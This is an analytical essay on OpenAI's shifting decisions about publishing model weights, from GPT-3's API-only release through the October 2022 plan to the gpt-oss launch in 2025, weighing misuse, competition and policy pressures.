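OpenAI argued that, because of their size, many of the models behind the API were expensive to run and took expertise to deploy, so hardly anyone except larger companies could have benefited from the weights. GPT-3's 175 billion weights fill 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, compared with about 3 gigabytes for the full GPT-2. A user would have needed at least eleven of the 32-gigabyte graphics processors then common in data centres just to hold GPT-3's weights.

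The models' size was a good reason to offer an API but a poor reason to withhold the weights, because OpenAI could have offered the API and published the weights too. A small business that cannot run GPT-3 loses nothing when OpenAI publishes it, and might gain if a larger company hosts the model and sells access, as Microsoft and Amazon did with gpt-oss in 2025. OpenAI also wrote only that "many" of its models were very large, so size does not explain why it withheld the smaller ones. OpenAI recounted the decision in its 2024 comment to the US government, repeating the reasons about money and misuse but leaving out the one about size.

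OpenAI wrote that it could not predict what people would do with its models, so it felt "inherently safer" to start with an API and widen access over time than to publish a model and find out later that it had harmful uses. OpenAI could reverse a decision to offer API access but not a decision to publish a model, so the argument does not require proof that GPT-3 was dangerous. It is strongest when nobody knows much about a model, as in June 2020.

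By the same reasoning, the case for withholding a model's weights should weaken as knowledge about the model accumulates. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had learned from several years of running the API how people misused models of GPT-3's level. It could then have published GPT-3 if those lessons were reassuring, as it had published the full GPT-2 after finding little abuse of the smaller versions, or said so if they were alarming. It did neither, and kept GPT-3's weights private long after the model had stopped being new.

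### Microsoft's licence

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services. OpenAI did not call the licence exclusive in this post, although the press did. It emphasised that API customers would keep their access. Unlike those customers, Microsoft received the model itself. Altman texted Musk the next month, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3", as reported in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

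Musk had complained publicly that the deal looked like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Altman replied that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft was the way to get them "with the least compromise". He added that OpenAI was still free to release its own work, and gave API access as an example. Musk suggested that OpenAI at least change its name.

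Altman defended the licence entirely in terms of money, but he was responding to Musk's complaint about Microsoft's influence, not to a question about misuse. His defence is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's motives than it seems. Licensing GPT-3 to one large, identifiable company is also compatible with caution, since Microsoft could monitor its customers much as OpenAI did. But the deal shows that OpenAI was willing to let a copy of GPT-3 leave its servers when the recipient was paying for OpenAI's research.

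Microsoft's interest in keeping the models scarce grew with its investment. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a court filing in which Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021 without announcing it. In return, they wrote, Microsoft gained the right to sell products based on any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human abilities). The two companies also agreed to share revenue. In June 2021, Microsoft released GitHub Copilot, its first product to use OpenAI's technology.

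The lawyers also claimed that Microsoft's board had limited its first investment to $1 billion in the hope that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". They were arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so they had reason to choose the most commercial passages. A more direct source is an email that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, sent to colleagues on 13 July 2022. It appears in *OpenAI x Microsoft*, an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that republishes emails from public records. Nadella wrote that he wanted Microsoft to own the intellectual property in the underlying models and complained that OpenAI held all of it. He said Microsoft's AI work was set to lose $4 billion the following year, and he wanted "a proprietary edge" in return for spending that much.

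Releasing the weights for free would have removed some of that advantage. An investor can discourage a release without forbidding it, because a company that needs the investor's next payment can work out what would be unwelcome. However, none of these messages shows Microsoft telling OpenAI to keep its weights private, and Altman's text does not make clear whether the contract would have let OpenAI publish them.

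### GPT-4 and Sutskever's change of mind

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it began to withhold information about its models as well as their weights. It had disclosed GPT-3's size, but its technical report on GPT-4 gave only the model's test results and omitted its size, the hardware and computing power used, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models.

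The misuse argument of 2020 does not justify this kind of secrecy. Knowing how many weights a model has does not help anyone write spam, and OpenAI can monitor requests and close accounts whether or not the public knows how it trained the model. A safety argument for this secrecy would have to be that details of the method would help other developers build equally powerful models, and that some of those developers might be careless or malicious. Sutskever had made a similar argument in his email of January 2016. But the developers who could have used such details soonest were OpenAI's well-funded competitors, so the safety and commercial arguments again both favored secrecy.

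Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was then the more prominent of the two reasons, and that he expected safety to overtake it as models became more powerful. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly. He argued that it made no sense to open-source AI if it was going to become extraordinarily powerful, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

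Sutskever's admission that competition came first is more persuasive than a claim that safety did, because he was speaking publicly for a company that benefited from sounding responsible. His retraction was also a smaller change of mind than it sounds. In 2016 he already expected openness to end as AI advanced, and he privately valued it partly as a way to recruit. His new claim was that OpenAI should not have been so open in the first place. He supported it with a prediction about future systems and did not cite any harm from GPT-2 or OpenAI's published research.

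OpenAI's 2024 comment makes it harder to argue that the company withheld its weights in these years because its models were severely dangerous. The company wrote that the ease of stripping safeguards from open weights had "limited consequences" for the moment, because even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky. It added that models which cost far less to build than the leading ones seemed much less likely to cause a catastrophe, and that their developers should not have to test for that risk.

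OpenAI was writing only about catastrophes, such as biological attacks, so ordinary fraud and hacking were still reasons to keep GPT-4 on its servers. Those reasons are real, but they weaken for an older model such as GPT-3 once other companies' models can do the same work. If OpenAI meant what it wrote, preventing disaster cannot have been its main reason for withholding GPT-3's weights in 2024.

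### What OpenAI did publish

OpenAI still released some of its work openly. In the 2024 comment, it cited the weights of CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It also cited Triton, a language for programming graphics processors that helps other developers build models. OpenAI said that open weights let academics study how a model works internally and let users run it on their own devices and adapt it.

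CLIP and Whisper, whose weights OpenAI released, could do a narrower range of tasks than the models it kept closed. Whisper turns speech into text and can do little else, while GPT-3 could attempt almost any task that a customer could put into English. OpenAI described both CLIP and Whisper as "state-of-the-art", which suggests that they were among the strongest models in their own fields and that OpenAI was not simply giving away its weaker work.

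Concern about misuse explains the pattern better. The abuses for which OpenAI closed API accounts, such as spam and harassment, mostly require a model that produces new material. CLIP and Whisper analyse existing material, so they would not have helped much with the disinformation that OpenAI had feared since GPT-2. They could still do harm, for example if a government used Whisper to transcribe thousands of intercepted phone calls.

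Commercial value would explain which weights stayed private just as well as the risk of misuse does. The Memo (2022) noted OpenAI's July 2022 announcement that GPT-3, Copilot and DALL-E 2, its image generator, had each attracted more than a million sign-ups. All three produced new material, and the weights of all three stayed private. People pay for a model that can write or draw on request, and the same ability makes it useful to a propagandist. The list of releases therefore can't be used to distinguish the two motives. That would require a model that was easy to misuse but not worth much to OpenAI, or the reverse.

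The comment also listed reasons why other AI companies published weights, including brand, recruitment and a community of outside developers who would improve the company's technology. These are commercial benefits, and OpenAI could get them by publishing the weights of CLIP and Whisper, without giving away the models that attracted its customers.

### The plan of October 2022

In 2022 OpenAI's leaders discussed releasing a model about as able as GPT-3 and small enough to run on consumer hardware, before Stability AI could publish its own. Altman described the model in an email to the board on 1 October. He wrote that there had been "extensive discussions around open source strategy" and that he would say more at the next board meeting, according to the passage Willison (2026) reproduced from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

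He thought a free model would deter rivals and their investors. A start-up raising $50 million to train an open model of GPT-3's level has to tell investors why anyone would use its model. If OpenAI already gives away an equally good one, the start-up has no answer, and the developers it hoped to attract are building on OpenAI's model instead.

OpenAI could do this because it had a much better model, GPT-4, in reserve. Helen Toner, then a board member, recalled in testimony quoted by Heath that the board had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 that summer. The planned model would have undercut some of OpenAI's cheaper API business, but customers who wanted the best model would still have had to pay for it.

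A model with GPT-3's abilities that could run on a consumer graphics card would also have been hard to build. A good consumer card in 2022 had 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 12 billion weights at 16 bits each. OpenAI would have had to get those abilities from a model roughly a fifteenth of GPT-3's size, or compress the weights heavily.

Text messages from the same year show that other leaders were thinking about Stability too. Sutskever wrote that his concern about open source was "that we're treating it as a side show", and that OpenAI was not going far enough to "really hurt stability". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, answered that OpenAI was missing a chance to set standards for a large and growing group of developers. She wanted to bring OpenAI's technology to as many people as possible, which she thought would help the company keep its lead and reduce competition.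 But she wrote that rushing something out within a couple of weeks just because Stability was about to open-source a similar model was "not in line at all with my motivations".

Heath dates these messages only to 2022 and does not identify the model, so they may concern a different release from the one in Altman's email. They still show that OpenAI's leaders were familiar with the idea of using open source against a competitor and disagreed about how far to take it.

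OpenAI's leaders considered other ways to keep money from competitors that October, so the line about funding in Altman's email to the board was more than a passing thought. After Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI, co-founded a rival lab called Inflection, Altman wrote that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for "a soft promise" not to back competitors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was preparing to put a similar condition to a prospective investor.

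OpenAI did not release the model. The board's decision does not appear in the email or in the messages that Heath collected. The company may have found the model too difficult to build, decided that it was unsafe, or turned to other projects. In November it launched ChatGPT, which was an immediate success, while negotiating a further $10 billion from Microsoft. The success and the negotiations would both have given it reasons to concentrate on paid products, but the timing alone does not show that they ended the plan.

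### What the private documents can show about motive

Altman's email is strong evidence that competition shaped OpenAI's thinking about open models in 2022. People have less reason to sound noble when writing to colleagues than a company does when writing for the public, and Altman would hardly have wanted regulators to read that he hoped to discourage other releases. The email is much weaker evidence that safety played no part. He might have written it if OpenAI cared only about beating Stability, but also if the company had already concluded that a model of GPT-3's level was safe enough to publish and was now discussing when to do it.

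The email also shows that Altman saw a commercial advantage in giving a model away, so idealism was not the only reason to publish one. He proposed releasing a model roughly as capable as the one OpenAI had thought safer to keep behind an API two years earlier. That suggests OpenAI no longer thought the risk of misuse ruled out publishing a model at that level, either because experience had reassured it or because it expected Stability to publish one anyway. In the second case, competition had also reduced the added risk of OpenAI publishing its own.

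In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote to Musk that a laboratory unable to compete with Google might be "helping them out ‘for free’" by doing its research in the open, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. According to The Verge, Musk forwarded the analysis to Sutskever and Brockman and commented that Karpathy was right. OpenAI's leaders had therefore read a purely competitive argument against openness a year before they withheld GPT-2, though this does not establish that they acted on it.

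Lawyers and journalists chose these passages from thousands of pages, and neither side in the lawsuit was trying to compile a balanced history. Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins* points out that OpenAI had published a heavily redacted version of one of the emails in 2024, before the trial brought out the fuller text. OpenAI accused Musk of quoting selectively and published longer extracts from internal notes in *The truth Elon left out*, but those extracts were also a selection. Readers therefore can't tell from the published messages about competition whether there were many more about misuse.

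Altman's paragraph is an especially small sample of the discussions, since he mentioned a long one that had already taken place and another still to come. Minutes of the next board meeting would be more useful than any of the text messages because they could show whether anyone objected on safety grounds and why OpenAI had still not published a language model by the end of 2024.

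## How competition led OpenAI to announce an open model in 2025

At the start of 2025, GPT-2 was still OpenAI's newest open language model. In January DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival American systems at a much lower cost. Investors were alarmed, and Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* put the technology market's losses at $1 trillion. By the end of March, Altman had announced that OpenAI would release an open model of its own.

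### From R1 to the announcement

Altman discussed the idea publicly on 31 January, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit (Fortune, 2025). According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"*, a user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Altman answered that the company was discussing it. He personally thought OpenAI had "been on the wrong side of history here" and needed "a different open source strategy" (Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed, and that it was "not our current highest priority".

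Several later news reports repeated only the phrase about history. In the full reply, Altman gave a personal opinion on a question that OpenAI had not settled. He did not mention DeepSeek, but around that time he also conceded that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to release open-weight reasoning LLM without usage restrictions*.

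On 18 February 2025, Sam Altman asked users of X what would be more useful "for our next open source project", as if a release were already decided. The poll, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025), offered a small model about as capable as OpenAI's compact reasoning model o3-mini, or the best model that would fit on a phone. The first option won with 53.9% of the votes, according to Lin and Wu's *OpenAI delays open-weight model as Chinese rivals close in*. A phone model would mainly have helped app developers, while a model at o3-mini's level would have competed more directly with R1. OpenAI therefore seems to have decided to release an open model before deciding its purpose.

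OpenAI formally announced its plan for an open-weight model on Monday 31 March. Altman said the company had been thinking about such a release "for a long time" but had put other priorities first, according to Learn Prompting's *OpenAI to Release 'Very, Very Good' Open-Weight Language Model* (2025). In a post reported by Reuters, he wrote that OpenAI still had "some decisions to make", so it would meet developers in San Francisco within a few weeks and later in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. It also posted an online feedback form that asked applicants which open models they had used before, according to TechRepublic's *Developers Wanted*. OpenAI could have learned from the answers whose customers it was trying to win.

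| Date in 2025 | Step | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Altman's remark on Reddit | OpenAI had been wrong about openness |
| 18 February | Poll on X | To find out which model would be more useful |
| 31 March | Announcement | Developers and customers had asked for it |
| 10 June | First postponement | An unexpected research result |
| 11 July | Second postponement | More safety tests |
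| 5 August | Release, with the first published risk tests | Wider access, and test results below the High level |

OpenAI announced the model on 31 March but did not publish any risk test results for it until 5 August, 127 days later. On the day of the announcement, Altman promised to evaluate the model under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for measuring severe risks, and to do extra work because people would modify it after release. Johannes Heidecke, who spoke for OpenAI on safety, said the company would not release a model that might pose catastrophic risks.

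The tests could therefore have stopped the release, but they cannot explain why OpenAI announced it. By March, the company may have had reassuring private results for similar models, but it could not have had any for the finished gpt-oss because it was still asking developers what to build.

### Customers that an API could not serve

In the spring, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote that the company planned an open model mainly because developers and many business and government customers had asked for one (statement reproduced in Lambert, 2025, *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*). He listed uses for which an API was not enough: fine-tuning for specialised tasks, controlling how quickly the model responds, running it on the customer's own premises, and keeping full control of data.

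If a bank's rules forbid sending customers' files outside its own computers, it cannot summarise loan applications with a model that runs only on OpenAI's or Microsoft's servers, however good or cheap the model is. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, quoted Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, who gave two examples of such customers, a financial company like this one and a manufacturer that wants AI inside factory machines with no internet connection.

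Fine-tuning raises a similar difficulty. A hospital could in principle train an API model on its own records, but it would have to upload them first. With the weights, it can train the model in its own building. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the models with early partners, including the French telecoms company Orange and the data platform Snowflake. Some hosted the models on their own premises for data security, and some fine-tuned them on specialised data.

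OpenAI could also reach customers of other cloud companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) pointed out that competing providers would be allowed to host the model, whereas OpenAI's paid models were available only from OpenAI and Microsoft. A business that used only Amazon's servers could then use an OpenAI language model without moving or opening a second account.

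These customers pay OpenAI nothing to download gpt-oss, but OpenAI hoped they would buy something else from it. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Goldman that OpenAI could not offer a complete service to a company that needed part of the work done in its own data centre or on a device. For that part, the company had to use someone else's open model. Google already met both needs by selling access to its large Gemini models and offering its smaller Gemma models for download.

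OpenAI designed gpt-oss to fit this arrangement by making the models compatible with its Responses API, which developers use to send requests to its paid models. A developer can therefore move work between gpt-oss and the paid models without rewriting much software. In its launch post, OpenAI told developers who wanted images, built-in tools or close integration with its platform that its API models remained "the best option". The bank could run gpt-oss on its loan files and pay OpenAI for a stronger model to draft its public reports. If it had started with Alibaba's Qwen instead, it would have had less reason to choose OpenAI for the reports.

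This is a common way to sell software, and it gives OpenAI a believable motive. Its success depends on how many free users later pay, which OpenAI did not estimate publicly at launch. The flexibility that attracts these customers also makes it easy for them to leave, since someone who has set up computers to run one open model can usually switch to another.

### Why OpenAI could give away a model near o4-mini

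A free model almost as good as o4-mini was bound to take some sales from o4-mini. On launch day Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, set out the prices in Interconnects' *gpt-oss*. OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini. He estimated that gpt-oss would cost at least ten times less to run. A company that sent a billion tokens a month and received 200 million would pay OpenAI $1,980 for o4-mini. By Lambert's estimate, it could do similar work with gpt-oss for less than $200.

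Lambert offered two explanations for why OpenAI would undercut itself. It might have wanted to make cheap API models unprofitable just before it released GPT-5, which it hoped would win the highest-paying customers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash would also have to compete with gpt-oss. Or OpenAI might have concluded that its advantage now lay in ChatGPT's audience, which was heading for a billion weekly users, rather than in its models. Casual users are unlikely to leave ChatGPT to run a 61-gibibyte model on a rented graphics processor.

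The release dates are consistent with his first explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, two days after gpt-oss, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025). From then on, anyone who wanted OpenAI's best model had to pay for it, and that model was much more capable than the free one. OpenAI had been in a similar position in 2022, when it considered publishing a GPT-3-level model while holding GPT-4 in reserve.

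Outsiders had expected OpenAI to limit the release more than it did, to protect its paid products. Rao predicted in April that the model would be big but not too big, because OpenAI could not risk competing with itself. Lambert guessed that it would have about 30 billion weights. The larger gpt-oss model has almost four times as many and performed almost as well as a model that OpenAI was still selling. OpenAI apparently thought that a weaker model would attract too few developers to be worth publishing, as one would expect if it was worried about good free alternatives.

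OpenAI limited the risk to its business in other ways. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, observed that OpenAI had trained the models using only publicly known components, so competitors would learn little about how it built its best ones. Goldman also quoted Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who described this as the usual compromise for companies that publish weights, which share something useful while they "minimize the IP leak". OpenAI also left out the base models, which have not yet been trained to answer questions and which researchers often prefer. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi wrote that the models were clearly good at the reasoning tasks they were aimed at but had very little knowledge of the world. Customers who needed broad knowledge or image recognition still had a reason to pay for OpenAI's other models.

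### The open models OpenAI was up against

The main open models in the West were Meta's Llama models, which had passed a billion downloads by early March, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI seeks to make its upcoming open AI model best-in-class* (2025). That figure overstates the number of users, because one team may download a model many times, but it still shows that developers had become used to building on somebody else's weights.

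Meta's licence excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users, to stop large competitors from building on Llama. When Altman announced OpenAI's model, he said the company would not do "anything silly" like that. The Apache 2.0 licence that OpenAI chose has no such limit. Few companies have close to 700 million users, so the difference directly affected almost nobody. But a simpler licence saves a company's lawyers some work, and Lambert had predicted that OpenAI would use one to undercut Meta and Google.

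The strongest Chinese models were much larger than gpt-oss. DeepSeek's V3 had 671 billion weights and used 37 billion at a time, while Kimi K2, from the start-up Moonshot AI, had about a trillion and used 32 billion. Even compressed as tightly as the experts in gpt-oss, they would take up about 356 and 531 gigabytes. A user would need at least five 80-gigabyte processors for V3 and seven for K2, compared with one for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI was therefore competing mainly on how much reasoning a customer could get from modest hardware. Alibaba also had a model for such hardware, a version of Qwen with 30 billion weights that used 3 billion at a time and was a close match for gpt-oss-20b.

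OpenAI declined to compare gpt-oss's scores with those of DeepSeek or Qwen. At the press briefing, it said it was confident in the comparisons with its own models and that others could run further tests and "make up their own minds". Goldman noted that Chinese models had recently beaten American rivals on important reasoning tests. If gpt-oss had clearly beaten the Chinese models, OpenAI would probably have said so, although it may have wanted to avoid advertising its competitors. On launch day, Lambert judged that gpt-oss was among the best open models, but he wanted others to reproduce OpenAI's scores before anyone relied on them.

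### What OpenAI and outside analysts gave as the reason

At the launch, OpenAI's leaders talked about access and hardly mentioned rivals. Altman said he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible", and Greg Brockman called the models "complementary" to OpenAI's other products. The launch post mentioned emerging markets and small organisations that could not afford commercial models. OpenAI told reporters that the release was a proactive effort to give users what they wanted.

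Altman was more direct in remarks to CNBC that appeared on 18 August, saying that without a release by OpenAI, the world would have come to rely mostly on Chinese open models. He said this risk was not the only factor in the decision but that it "loomed large", according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sounds alarm on China's next-gen AI advances*.

This is the most direct evidence that competition influenced the decision, since the person who announced the model said so himself. But he said it afterward, in a conversation about the rivalry between the United States and China, when an American company had an interest in presenting its product as an answer to Chinese ones. The sequence of events from January to March independently supports his account.

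Analysts disagreed about how much DeepSeek influenced OpenAI's decision. Interconnected's *From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss* argued that R1, a reasoning model, had paved the way for OpenAI to release its own. Rao did not see the announcement as a big reaction to DeepSeek. He thought that companies were getting more of their value from the systems they built around models, that open models had become a large part of that work, and that OpenAI would lose influence if it stayed out. Rao had some stake in this view, since Databricks was among the companies hosting gpt-oss at launch.

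The two accounts are closely related. If a bank refuses to use OpenAI's API but has no other good model, it will either wait or change its rules, so OpenAI loses nothing. Once the bank can download R1 or Qwen, OpenAI may lose it as a customer for years. Customers had wanted privacy and control long before 2025, but better open models gave them a way to get both, which made their requests harder for OpenAI to ignore.

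### Why in 2025 and not in 2023

Competition alone is too general to explain the 2025 announcement, because OpenAI had faced open rivals for years. Llama had been available since 2023. When Lambert changed jobs that autumn, people at OpenAI told him about substantial discussions on returning to open releases. OpenAI's March 2024 comment to the US government also showed that it knew what other companies gained from publishing weights, yet it published no language model's weights in 2023 or 2024.

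One possible reason OpenAI did not announce an open model sooner is that earlier open rivals did not threaten its best paid models. Lambert recalled that in 2024 Llama 3 was "pretty much all we had to get excited about". Customers who needed the best results still had to buy them from OpenAI or another closed laboratory. Fast Company Middle East added that Meta made its money from advertising, so it could give Llama away without hurting its main business. OpenAI sold access to its models, so it had more to lose by copying Meta.

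R1 was different because it was a reasoning model, the kind of product that had most recently put OpenAI ahead. Goldman reported indications that DeepSeek had used answers from o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, to help train R1. If so, keeping o1's weights private had not stopped a rival from reproducing much of its ability and giving it away. OpenAI had previously said it withheld models partly because Chinese companies might copy its technology. After R1, withholding weights offered less protection against copying, while Chinese companies gained users with their own open models.

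This answer explains the timing well. Altman made his remark within weeks of R1, one of the two options in his February poll was a small reasoning model, and OpenAI eventually published a reasoning model. It explains less well why OpenAI continued the project. Lin and Wu cited a report in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that R1 had narrowed the gap between open and closed models only briefly, until o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro widened it again. If OpenAI had been reacting only to R1's scores, it could have dropped the project in the spring.

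By then OpenAI had publicly promised an open model, and Altman repeated the promise at the TED conference and before a US Senate committee, according to ASCII.jp (2025). Breaking it would have been embarrassing. Chinese companies also kept releasing open models. Regaining the lead with its API models did not help OpenAI with customers who could not use an API, because the best model available to them was the best open one.

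Smaller models had also improved. Lambert wrote in the spring of 2025 that models of GPT-4's class had become small enough for companies to run privately. Developers could build far more capable models for a given amount of memory than in 2022, which made the product customers had been asking for practical. R1 probably explains why OpenAI prioritized an old idea when it did, but without this progress OpenAI would have had less worth publishing.

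Rivals may also have influenced OpenAI's view of the danger. Lambert argued in Interconnects that Meta and the Chinese companies had shown OpenAI there was "no risk here", which opened the way to a release. He overstated what their experience could show, because the absence of visible disasters was weak evidence about skilled attackers, as it had been with GPT-2. But each capable open model already available reduced the added risk of releasing another. R1 therefore weakened an argument against releasing a model, in addition to giving OpenAI a commercial reason to do so.

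### The two postponements

OpenAI had planned to release the model in early summer. On 10 June Altman wrote that it would come later in the summer because the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025). He did not say what this was, but the reason concerned the model's quality rather than its safety, so OpenAI's account of this first delay is compatible with a wish to beat its rivals. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) stressed how crowded the market was and how much even a slight delay could matter.

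OpenAI delayed the model a second time on Friday 11 July, the week before it was due. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. Gizmodo's *OpenAI hits pause on its Meta killer* (2025) quoted him explaining that the weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model "phenomenal" and added that "this one can't be deprecated", or retired.

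The competing explanation for the delay is that the model was not yet good enough. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* noted that Moonshot AI had introduced Kimi K2 that same week. On 10 July, The Decoder relayed a report that OpenAI's model matched o3-mini, and in August OpenAI claimed near-parity with the stronger o4-mini. Under this explanation, OpenAI saw K2 and spent three more weeks improving its model. Clark's phrase would also fit, because a disappointing model released under OpenAI's name would have stayed in circulation permanently.

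The evidence for this is weak. The two events may have happened in the same week by coincidence, and the comparison to o3-mini may have been a rough description or carried over from the February poll. *GPT-OSS, OpenAI's first open-weights models since GPT-2* placed the finished models ahead of o3-mini but behind o4-mini, so the July report was roughly accurate.

Documents support the safety explanation. On 5 August, OpenAI published its test results and the recommendations of outside reviewers, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2025) later described making 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and to its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results. OpenAI had asked for changes it could make within 14 business days. The release came 16 business days after the July postponement, which left enough time for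 such changes.

These documents prove that OpenAI did the safety work, but not that the work caused the delay. The match between the two periods would be stronger evidence of that if METR's recommendations had arrived just before 11 July, and weaker if OpenAI had acted on them in June. OpenAI may also have used the extra weeks to improve the model's performance while the tests ran. Still, the company had more reason to delay gpt-oss for safety tests than it would have had to delay a model on its own servers, because it could not recall the weights after release.

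## Political and legal pressure on OpenAI to open its models

The US government began officially encouraging open models 13 days before OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate to consider licences for the most powerful models. When it released the models, OpenAI was also fighting a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of betraying its founding promises. Government policy and the lawsuit could each have pushed the company towards publishing weights, but only if they came before it decided to do so.

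### Altman's proposal for licences

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would make, Altman said he would create a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences. He would also require each model to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself onto other computers, and have independent experts check the results.

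Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that new rules should not stop small companies, researchers or open-source projects working at a smaller scale. He said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing a developer used, but he preferred one based on what a model could do. A model should require a licence, he said, if it could, for example, manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour or help create novel biological agents. He told another senator that he had in mind future systems much more powerful than the models of 2023.

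The licensing scheme would have suited OpenAI's business better than it suited open release. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could revoke licences, and Altman agreed. If OpenAI had lost its licence for GPT-4, it could have switched the model off, but a developer could not have recalled published weights. A cautious agency would therefore have had good reason to refuse licences for open models above the threshold, even if Altman did not intend that. The exemption for weaker models would also have protected fewer open developers as their models improved, unless the agency kept raising the threshold.

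Congress did not create the agency, and OpenAI soon asked for less. In its March 2024 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, OpenAI did not mention licences. It wrote that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess catastrophic risks themselves and add safeguards where they found a high risk, whether the models were open or behind an API. OpenAI praised the government's AI Safety Institute for its "voluntary" approach.

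### The NTIA's advice to wait

The NTIA had asked for comments because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open weights. It received 332 comments and published its conclusions on 30 July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found insufficient evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* therefore advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

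In the meantime, the government was to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. The NTIA suggested measuring how long open models took to gain an ability that had first appeared in a leading closed model. If the gap were a year, officials who saw a closed model do something dangerous would have about a year to prepare for an open model that could do the same.

The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk over a broad baseline of existing technologies, which included closed models and models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The full GPT-2 would have been part of that baseline, while both gpt-oss models are large enough to be in the class that concerned the agency. Including closed models in the baseline makes an open model look safer when a closed one can do the same things, even though attackers can strip the safeguards only from the open model.

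The agency acknowledged a weakness in its advice, which was that evidence justifying restrictions might appear only after somebody had developed or released a dangerous model. Open weights can't be withdrawn once they are released, so waiting is safe only if each danger appears first in closed models and the government reacts before open models catch up.

Official advice now favoured letting developers decide whether to open their models, but OpenAI did not publish another language model's weights for a year.

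### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order after returning to office in January 2025, and on 23 January he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. His administration then invited suggestions for an AI Action Plan. The White House (2025) received more than 10,000 comments by the time the consultation closed on 15 March. OpenAI sent its submission on 13 March, signed by Christopher Lehane, its vice-president for global affairs.

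Lehane (2025) argued for much lighter regulation than Altman had in 2023. He complained of 781 AI bills in the American states and proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership in which companies would share information about risks with the federal government. In return, the government would shield them from state laws on the safety of advanced models. Altman made a similar argument before another Senate committee on 8 May, warning against ill-considered rules that would slow down American AI (Fortune, 2025).

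Lehane discussed open models in the section on export controls, where he proposed sorting countries into three tiers. The first would contain countries that committed to democratic principles for AI, and the second those that had failed to stop others from diverting American chips. The third would contain China and a few countries aligned with it, and the United States would prohibit them all from using "democratic AI systems". Lehane wrote that making open models readily available to developers abroad would strengthen America's advantage. He called the choice between open and closed AI "a false choice" because the country needed both. He also wanted any controls on weights to balance protecting American intellectual property against getting American models used instead of Chinese ones.

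These proposals are hard to combine. A government can block the export of chips or close foreign accounts on an API, but it cannot publish weights for other countries without also making them available to China. When OpenAI released gpt-oss five months later, its Apache 2.0 licence let a company in Shanghai use and alter the models on the same terms as one in Paris. OpenAI could reply that the benefit of reaching friendly countries outweighed the drawbacks, especially since its strongest models stayed on its own servers. But that would be a reason to accept that China will get the models rather than a reason for a ban.

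The submission's warning about DeepSeek had a similar problem. Lehane wrote that users of its free models gave up their privacy, because Chinese law could force the company to hand over their data. This worry is reasonable for DeepSeek's app and API, but not for a copy of R1 on a private computer. Lehane also worried that the Chinese government could make DeepSeek manipulate its models to cause harm. That is more relevant to downloaded weights, since any hidden behaviour trained into a model is copied with the file.

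### The AI Action Plan

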